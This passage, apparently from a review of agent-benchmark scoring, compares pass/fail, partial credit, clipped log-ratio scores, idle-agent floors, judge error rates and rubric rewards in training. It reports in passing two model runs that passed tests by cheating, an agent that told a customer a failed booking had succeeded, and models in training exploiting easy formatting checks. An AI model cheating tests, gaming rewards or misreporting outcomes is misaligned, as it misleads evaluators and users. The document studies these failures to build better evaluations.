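Partial credit for responses below the passing standard also helps in the consulting benchmark of Asthana and colleagues. On 45 of 70 tasks, none of the three agents gave an acceptable response, and only the graded scores show which came closest. This advantage can shrink as agents improve. In *Act As a Real Researcher*, the difference between the share of checks passed and the share of tasks passed was largest among the weaker agents and one of the smallest for the strongest configuration.

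### A higher bar moves the problem

The obvious remedy for a ten-way tie is to ask for more than the median human. Dong and colleagues tested this by dividing 141 ALE-Bench models into 46 released by the end of 2025 and 95 released later:

| Scoring rule | Tiers among the top ten earlier models | Tiers among the top ten later models | Earlier models with zero on every task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail: median human | 1 | 1 | 9% |
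| Pass/fail: contest winner | 1 | 2 | 89% |
| Pass/fail: bar chosen to separate the earlier models | 2 | 1 | 0% |
| Credit up to the median human | 2 | 1 | 0% |
| Six bars on each task | 2 | 3 | 0% |
| Graded credit beyond the median human | 2 | 3 | 0% |

Requiring a model to match the contest winner separates some of the later models, but 89% of the earlier models and 73% of the later ones never do so and all score zero. The bar chosen to suit the earlier models separates them but leaves the later ones tied. Each bar distinguishes agents whose ability is close to it, much as EverydayBench's pass threshold is most sensitive to runs just above or below it.

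Sakana AI, which developed ALE-Bench with AtCoder, reports that its agent took first place in a live AtCoder contest against 804 people, using about $1,300 of computing. So even a benchmark that raised its pass mark to the winner's score would eventually have to raise it again, and each change would make old scores harder to compare with new ones.

The evidence has some limitations. Dong and colleagues had to reconstruct the release dates of 63 later models, though the 32 with verifiable dates still form one tier under pass/fail and three under graded credit. They also validate the graded score by its rank correlation with AtCoder's contest rating, which is 0.94 for the later models. That rating comes from the same contest results, so the correlation shows that the new score preserves the contest's information, but not that the contests measure ability well. The experiment also doesn't simulate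 the harder tasks that a real new version of a benchmark would add along with a higher bar.

### The clipped log-ratio

Their proposed score needs two fixed points for each task. Let J be the quantity the agent achieved, such as a speedup, J_base a baseline such as the original program, and J_ref the reference. Let G be 1 if the work passes the basic tests of correctness and 0 if it doesn't. Then

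score = G × min(3, max(0, log(J / J_base) / log(J_ref / J_base)))

A run no better than the baseline scores 0, one that equals the reference scores 1, and no run scores more than 3. Suppose an expert made a program four times faster. Correct solutions would earn:

| Agent's speedup | Pass/fail | Credit up to the expert | Linear score | Clipped log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8× | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
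| 2× | 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 4× | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8× | 1 | 1 | 2.33 | 1.50 |
| 16× | 1 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| 200× | 1 | 1 | 66.33 | 3 |

The linear score divides a result's distance from the baseline by the expert's distance, and one extremely good result can dominate it. On ALE-Bench, 5% of the tasks account for 79% of the linear score, compared with 11% of the log-ratio score.

The logarithm follows from two requirements. First, changing the unit, say from seconds to minutes, shouldn't change the score, so the score can depend only on the ratio of J to the baseline. Second, successive improvements should add up, so that doubling the speed twice earns twice as much as doubling it once. Among continuous functions, only a logarithm meets both requirements. The formula also works when lower values are better. If the original program takes 40 seconds and the expert's takes 10, a 5-second version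 scores log(5/40)/log(10/40), or 1.5.

Clipping scores at 3 keeps tasks with a weak reference from distorting the average. On one SWE-fficiency task, the expert's version is only 1.001 times as fast as the original. An agent that doubled the speed would score log 2/log 1.001, or about 693, and that task alone would raise its average over 498 tasks by 1.39. With the clip, one task can add at most 3/498, or 0.006. The exact limit matters little on ALE-Bench, where the clip affects 4% of runs, but removing the clip puts the ten best earlier models back in a single tier.

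*AgentHPOBench* (2026), which tests how well agents tune machine-learning experiments, has the same problem with small gaps between baseline and reference. It limits each task's score to between −1 and 1, where 1 is the reference, so runs that beat the reference earn no extra credit. *JANUS* (2026), a system for automated research, places the reference at 0.5 on a scale that ends at 1. For a measure such as accuracy, with a baseline of 0, a maximum of 1 and a reference of 0.80, a run at 0.90 scores about 0.72. This scale gives credit for beating the reference without letting any task dominate, and it suits measures with a natural maximum better than the log-ratio does.

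### Thirteen Terminal-Bench tasks, measured again

Some pass/fail tests already measure a quantity and then discard it. For example, one of the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 requires the agent to speed up a slow database query. The test times the new query and compares the time with a threshold, but records only whether the query passed.

Dong and colleagues re-ran 13 such tasks, changing the tests only to make them print the measurement. Four models attempted each task three times, for 156 runs. Under pass/fail scoring, Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied, and only GPT-5.3-codex had a different score.

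The tied models differed widely on some measurements. On a task to speed up a portfolio calculation, all their runs passed, but Opus 5's median speedup was 10.9× and the others' was 1.3×, about the same as the reference solution's. On a task to reconstruct a neural network, their median errors ranged from 0.016 to 0.60. Of all the passing runs, 69% beat the reference.

Those differences don't give a clear overall ranking. The measurements separate four of the six pairs of models, and pass/fail separates three. The extra pair, Opus 5 and Gemini, can't be told apart if only passing runs count. Three attempts per task are too few for a clearer ranking, so the re-run is better evidence about single tasks than about which model is best.

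It also shows that the discarded numbers can help expose cheating. Two GPT-5.3-codex runs had passed by cheating the test, and both stood out because their measurements looked abnormal, which a pass/fail score would have hidden.

### Checks at several levels

A weighted list of checks normally describes a finished job, so its score measures progress towards a fixed standard. An agent that goes well beyond the standard gets the same score of 1 as an agent that just meets it. Changing the weights or giving more partial credit for unfinished work can't change this.

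More checks can separate models better if they test the same quantity at higher levels. The rule with six bars per task, which gave three tiers among the later models, is in effect a list of six checks. For the program that takes 40 seconds originally and 10 seconds after the expert's changes, a designer could write equally weighted checks for finishing within 20, 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 and 0.625 seconds. Each halving of the time earns another sixth of the points, so the weighted score follows the log-ratio in steps, and the last check is at the time where the log-ratio score would be clipped. The expert passes two checks and scores 0.33, while an agent that gets the time down to 4 seconds passes three and scores 0.50.

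Any strict pass criterion would have to exclude such checks, because otherwise the expert's own solution would fail. Dong and colleagues first report how many runs are acceptable and then, separately, how good they are.

The method applies only where more of something is better. In Terminal-Bench 2.0, 18 of the 89 tasks test a quantity against a threshold. Dong and colleagues found no such tasks in samples of 30 from SWE-bench Verified, 30 from the desktop benchmark OSWorld-Verified and 20 from the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench, although samples that small could miss them even if they made up 10–15% of a benchmark. Designers can rewrite some tasks to measure a quantity, as Terminal-Bench does in a separate challenge to make the Rust compiler faster without breaking its tests. A consulting report has no single number to improve, so the log-ratio can't grade it.

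When a task has only one correct result, such as a flight booked on the right date, passing runs can still differ in cost. Six agents are tied at the top of Terminal-Bench 2.0, but the amount of text their models process in a typical run varies by a factor of 7.3. For the four with known prices, the median cost per run ranges from $0.44 to $2.47. Dong and colleagues report cost alongside quality and advise against combining them into one score, because on ALE-Bench a combined score mostly ranked the models by how cheap they were.

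## Credit that was not earned: idle agents, missing outputs and lenient judges

An agent that does nothing should score 0, but on many benchmarks it would score more because some checks already pass when the task begins. For example, a check that no other customer's record has changed will pass for any agent that never opens the database. The points on such checks can add up to a large share of the total. Poeltl and colleagues estimate that an unchanged workbook would score around 50% on MBABench-2.0.

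Pass/fail grading has the same flaw. A run on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, passes if the agent leaves the database in the right state and gives whatever answer the task requires. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, found that an agent that does nothing would pass 5 of the 115 retail tasks (4.3%), because those tasks require no change to the database and no particular output.

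Deleting the five tasks might be a mistake, because leaving the records alone can be the right response, for instance when a customer asks for something the shop's rules forbid. But an agent that recognizes this and explains it gets the same pass as one that never replies. Checking whether the agent answered the customer would distinguish the two.

### Dropping checks or subtracting the floor

The easiest way to find a benchmark's score floor is to run an agent that does nothing. Incident-Arena requires that such an agent fail every task, which is enough for pass/fail grading. Under weighted scoring, an idle agent can fail every task and still get a third of the points, so designers also need to know its score.

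Suppose a task has ten equal checks, three of which hold at the start. They test that the agent hasn't damaged anything, and the other seven test its work. A designer could drop the three checks, or keep them and subtract the floor:

adjusted score = (score − idle agent's score) / (1 − idle agent's score)

| Agent | Plain score | Three checks dropped | Floor subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
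| Careful: does 4 of 7 parts, damages nothing | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Careless: does 5 of 7 parts, fails 2 damage checks | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.43 |

Dropping the checks ranks the careless agent first, because nothing else tests for damage. It is better suited to checks that agents are unlikely to fail, such as whether the input file still exists. Subtracting the floor keeps the ranking within a task but can change the ranking across several tasks, because it stretches score differences most where the floor is highest. It can also give a negative score to an agent that does damage and no useful work. If the damage would be serious, the designer can make the check critical.

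*OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, sets two reference points for each task, a floor for missing, invalid or rule-breaking submissions and a baseline for the solution the agent starts with. The distinction is useful because an agent that returns working code unchanged has achieved nothing, but its user is still better off than one who receives broken code.

### Full marks for a missing summary

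A more basic failure is to give points for work that doesn't exist. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run on WildClawBench, a benchmark of long everyday tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.8 had to summarize a book chapter. It read the chapter and stopped without writing anything. The benchmark's validity check marked the submission invalid, yet the run received full marks. Requiring a valid submission before scoring lowered the result from 1 to 0.

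Shao and colleagues attribute the score to the grader, not to a trick by the model. They audited 105 WildClawBench runs that looked suspicious and found misleading scores in 6, so the case doesn't show how common the problem is.

Their remedy is simple to state. Let V be 1 if the agent produced a valid output and 0 otherwise. Then

score = V × weighted score

EverydayBench has a similar rule that gives an output in the wrong format a score of 0. The validity test should probably check only basics, such as whether the file opens and isn't empty. A strict formatting test would give a zero for a small fault, as a badly chosen critical check does.

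### Giving the grader answers of known quality

Zhang and colleagues audited their own benchmark, ComtradeBench, and found that a valid file can still be worthless. In this benchmark, an agent collects trade records from an unreliable data service and submits them with a description of the records and a log of its actions. The grader awards up to 100 points, 30 of them for correctness, but the correctness check only compares the number of records submitted with the number stated in the agent's own description.

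They gave the grader submissions whose quality they already knew:

| Submission | Score |
|---|---|
| Correct records | 0.987 |
| Invented records with a matching description | 0.987 |
| No records, but a tidy description and log | 0.648 |
| Correct records with a contradictory description | about 0.59 |

An empty file outscored a file of correct records. Changing the weights couldn't fix this, because none of the grader's six categories compares the records with the true ones. The flaw also affected real runs of a deduplication task in which the models did all the work themselves. Llama-3.3-70B averaged 0.52 with no correct records, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.95 with all of them correct. A grader that checked the records against the true ones would have given them 0 and 1.

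Zhang and colleagues recommend testing any grader with five control submissions: a correct one, an empty one, an invented one, one full of duplicates and one whose description contradicts its data. They tried a similar set on the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, which grades whether models call software tools properly. The grader judged five prepared answers to each of 400 questions and made no mistakes in 2,000 verdicts. The test needed no calls to a model.

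These controls are mostly either correct or worthless, so they do little to test partial credit. A benchmark that gives partial credit could add a half-finished submission to check its score, much as Gandhi and colleagues did with their human-made attempts for PPT-Eval.

An agent can also submit a correct answer that it didn't work out. *TwinLab-Bench* (2026), which tests AI scientists in simulated laboratories, often splits a key finding into two checks: whether the conclusion is right, and whether the agent reached it from evidence gathered in that run. An agent that remembers or guesses the answer should pass only the first.

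### What a judge's mistakes do to a score

A judge can create a floor even when no check holds at the start, by accepting work that doesn't meet the criteria. Let t be the probability that a judge accepts a check the agent met, and f the probability that it accepts one the agent didn't meet. A perfect judge has t = 1 and f = 0. If an agent's true weighted score is s, then met checks carry a share s of the weight and unmet ones carry the rest, so

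expected score = t × s + f × (1 − s) = f + (t − f) × s

An empty answer has s = 0 and earns f on average. The gap between two agents' average scores is t − f times their true gap. With t = 0.95 and f = 0.20, agents A and B, whose true scores are 0.80 and 0.60, would average 0.80 and 0.65. A still leads, but the gap falls from 0.20 to 0.15.

Under strict pass, the judge has to accept every check. If its mistakes are independent, an answer passes with probability t raised to the number of checks it meets, times f raised to the number it doesn't. For a task with 20 equal checks and the same judge, that gives:

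| Checks truly met | Expected weighted score | Chance of a strict pass |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.95 | 36% |
| 19 | 0.91 | 7.5% |
| 10 | 0.58 | almost 0 |
| 0 | 0.20 | almost 0 |

False rejections lower a perfect answer's partial-credit score by only 0.05, but leave it with a 36% chance of a strict pass. That chance would be higher if the judge's mistakes tended to fall on the same answers, for instance because it couldn't open some files. False acceptances give an empty answer 0.20 under partial credit, but practically no chance of a strict pass.

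A pass threshold is a compromise between the two. With a threshold of 0.85, the judge has to accept 17 of the 20 checks, and a perfect answer passes about 98% of the time. But an answer that truly meets only 16 checks, and should fail, passes about a third of the time.

TwinLab-Bench guards against false acceptances on its most important checks. A run scores 0 if any core check misses full credit. When the judge gives a core check full credit, two more independent calls examine it, and the check scores 0 if either disagrees. If the three verdicts were independent, t would fall from 0.95 to about 0.86 and f from 0.20 to 0.008. For a report with five core checks, the effect would be:

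| Core checks truly met | Accepted by one verdict each | Accepted by three verdicts each |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 77% | 46% |
| Four of five | 16% | 0.4% |

The extra calls almost eliminate false passes, but they also cause over half of the correct reports to fail. Both effects are probably smaller in practice, because repeated calls to one model tend to repeat its mistakes. The tradeoff seems reasonable for a claimed scientific discovery, but much less so for a restaurant booking.

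### How often judges accept failed work

*Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) measured these error rates for whole runs on τ-bench, where the database shows which runs succeeded. It compared a judge using a general hand-written rubric with one using a rubric written from examples by a method called RubricForge. In this method, the judge grades some runs with known outcomes, and the model then reads the runs the judge got wrong and revises the criteria. The method keeps the version of the rubric that agrees best with a second set of known outcomes.

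The test had 62 runs, of which 10 had succeeded:

| Judge | Failed runs accepted | Successful runs accepted | Reported pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| General rubric | 9 of 52 | 2 of 10 | 17.7% |
| RubricForge | 6 of 52 | 2 of 10 | 12.9% |

The general judge's pass rate was close to the true rate of 16.1%, although nine of the eleven runs it passed had failed. Its false acceptances roughly balanced its false rejections, so an accurate overall pass rate is poor evidence that a judge can identify successful runs.

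RubricForge accepted a third fewer failures than the general judge. Quinn and colleagues overstate this as roughly half as many. The whole difference comes from three airline conversations. In one, the booking system rejected the payment because the amount didn't add up, but the agent told the customer that the booking had succeeded. The general judge accepted the agent's claim, while the judge using the induced rubric checked what the tools had returned.

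Three runs are too few to establish an improvement, and the difference in overall agreement isn't statistically significant. The judge was also a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, so these error rates don't describe current judges. The failure is still worth testing for, because a judge that reads only the agent's closing message can't detect that a booking failed.

Giving this judge four graded examples made it more lenient, and it accepted 17 of the 52 failures. A designer who adds examples to a judge's instructions should therefore measure its errors again.

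### Do judges agree more on the important checks?

If a judge's mistakes fell mainly on minor checks, the weights would limit the effect on the score. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) provides some evidence on this. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash graded the same reports from three research agents, using the 931 weighted checks of ResearcherBench, a benchmark of questions about AI research. On Cohen's κ, a measure of agreement, 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

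| Weight of check | Verdicts compared | Agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: nice to have | 990 | 74.2% | 0.48 |
| 2: supporting | 1,422 | 80.9% | 0.57 |
| 3: core finding | 381 | 80.8% | 0.53 |

The judges agree least on the minor checks, but giving those checks less weight does little to reduce the share of the score in dispute. The judges disagree on 21.5% of all verdicts, and those verdicts carry about 20.5% of the total weight. For Gemini Deep Research, the highest-scoring agent, agreement was lowest on the core checks (κ = 0.31).

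The disagreements also lean one way. In 452 of 600 cases, Gemini 3 Flash accepted a check that Sonnet 4.5 rejected. The effect on the average scores was uneven:

| Research agent | Sonnet 4.5 as judge | Gemini 3 Flash as judge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | 0.692 | 0.810 | 0.118 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 0.620 | 0.771 | 0.151 |
| Grok 3 DeepSearch | 0.579 | 0.618 | 0.039 |

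Both judges rank the agents in the same order, but the differences between their scores don't fit the formula with a single t and f. If Sonnet's verdicts are correct, a uniformly lenient judge should help the weakest agent most, because that agent has the most unmet checks for the judge to wrongly pass, but Grok gained the least. Leniency seems to depend on the agent's writing or the kind of check, so subtracting a fixed amount from every score wouldn't correct for it. Sonnet may also have been too strict, since nobody settled the disputed verdicts by hand.

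A benchmark can test judges on work that people have already graded. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) introduces a judge called Gandalf and BankerVerifierBench, a dataset for evaluating judges of agents' work. No alternative was reliably more accurate than Gandalf on any of the nine capabilities tested.

### Equal weights, unequal influence

Developers also use weighted scores to train models. In a common method called GRPO, the model writes several answers to one prompt, a judge scores them, and training makes the answers with above-average scores more likely. Only the score differences between answers to the same prompt matter, so points that every answer receives do no harm. But if scoring errors are larger on some checks than on others, they can still change which answer scores highest.

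Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, show how some checks can affect the score more than others even when all have the same weight. They define the gain of a check as the judge's average score when an answer meets it, minus its average score when an answer doesn't. For yes/no verdicts, the gain is t − f, where t is the rate at which the judge passes answers that meet the check and f is the rate at which it passes answers that don't. A check for a heading might have a gain close to 1, while one for a persuasive argument might have a gain of 0.4 because the judge often gets it wrong. Meeting a check with weight w and gain g raises the expected score by w × g, so the heading adds more than the argument when their weights are equal.

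Let K be the number of equally weighted checks. For two answers i and j, Fan and colleagues split the difference in score into three parts:

score of i − score of j = base + imbalance + noise

- The base is the average gain times the number of extra checks that i meets, divided by K.
- For the imbalance, take each check that only one of the answers meets, and find how far its gain lies above or below the average. Add these amounts up for i, subtract the total for j, and divide by K.
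- The noise is whatever remains, because the judge's score for a particular answer differs from its usual score for met or unmet checks.

In an example with three checks, the gains are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4, for an average of 0.57. Answer i meets the last two checks and answer j meets only the first. The base is 0.57/3, or 0.19 in favor of i. The imbalance is (−0.17 − 0.17 − 0.33)/3, or −0.22. These add to −0.03, so j wins by 0.03 on average even though it meets fewer checks.

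The imbalance can also help. It would have widened i's lead if i had met the first two checks and j only the third. Fan and colleagues used a small model, Mistral-7B, as the judge and found that scores ordered 99.0% of pairs correctly when the imbalance favored the better answer, and 86.4% when it favored the worse one.

### Why equalizing the gains made rankings worse

The obvious remedy is to rescale each check so that all the gains are equal. Fan and colleagues tried this using the correct labels, which a developer wouldn't normally have. They measured how often the scores put a whole group of answers in the right order, before and after rescaling:

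| Score from the judge | PointRubric | RubricHub-6 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence, on an unlimited scale | 75.3% → 70.3% | 14.9% → 12.4% |
| Yes/no verdict | 31.4% → 30.7% | 2.3% → 3.0% |
| Probability of "yes" | 74.6% → 71.7% | 13.5% → 12.6% |

Accuracy fell in five of the six cases. Rescaling divides each check's score by its gain, which also magnifies the noise. The noise is multiplied by 2.5 for a check with a gain of 0.4 but by only about 1.1 for a check with a gain of 0.9, so the checks that the judge is worst at scoring contribute the most noise.

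Their own method leaves the gains unequal but limits extreme scores. It finds a typical low and high score among the answers to a prompt, then moves any score outside that range to the nearest end. This raised accuracy from 75.3% to 77.2% on PointRubric and from 14.9% to 16.1% on RubricHub-6. Replacing Mistral-7B with a better judge, Qwen3.6-27B, helped much more, raising the original 75.3% and 14.9% to 84.9% and 37.0%.

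Fan and colleagues also compared equal weights with PointRubric's official weights, using five scoring methods and two judges. The official weights lowered accuracy in four of the ten combinations, raised it in four and made no difference in two. The changes ranged from a loss of 1.0 percentage point to a gain of 1.7. Fan and colleagues conclude that importance isn't a reliable basis for weights.

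This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the right order is defined by the number of checks each answer meets. Equal weights are meant to produce that order, while the official weights are meant to produce a different one. It is more surprising that the official weights did no worse. They helped with both judges when the scores were yes/no verdicts, probably because unequal weights break ties, which the test counts as mistakes. The comparison can't show whether an answer that meets the important checks is better than one that meets more of the minor ones.

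### What models learn from weighted scores

The choice of scoring method had a larger effect in training. Fan and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on writing prompts with 31 or 32 checks each, then tested it on a separate writing benchmark with a scale from 10 to 100:

| Training reward | Average test score |
|---|---|
| No training | 43.3 |
| Judge's original scores | 45.8 |
| Probability of "yes" | 48.5 |
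| Scores with extremes limited | 52.2 |

All three training methods used the same checks and the same judge. The results varied little across the three training runs of each method, but they concern one small model and one kind of writing.

Rao and Callison-Burch's training experiment gives some support to the worry that a model in training will exploit easy checks. They trained Qwen3-4B on 321 prompts with about seven yes/no checks each, using the weighted score from Gemini 3 Flash as the reward. On 81 separate validation prompts, the average score rose from 0.756 to 0.795 at the best of ten checkpoints. Checks on style, phrasing and format improved the most, while some checks on content and facts remained unsolved.

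The easier points may still have been earned, because the prompts test whether a model follows instructions, and a reply in the requested format does part of what the user wanted. The finding is exploratory, since Rao and Callison-Burch sorted the checks by keywords and looked at only a few groups of answers per checkpoint. Still, it suggests that an average score can rise mostly through formatting, and that developers should track content checks separately during training.

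Part of the improvement may also be specific to Gemini 3 Flash as the judge. When GPT-5.4-mini graded new answers from the models before and after training, the gain was 0.023 instead of 0.039 and was no longer statistically significant. The smaller gain could be due to the new judge or to chance, since the answers had changed too. Having both judges grade the same answers would be a better test.
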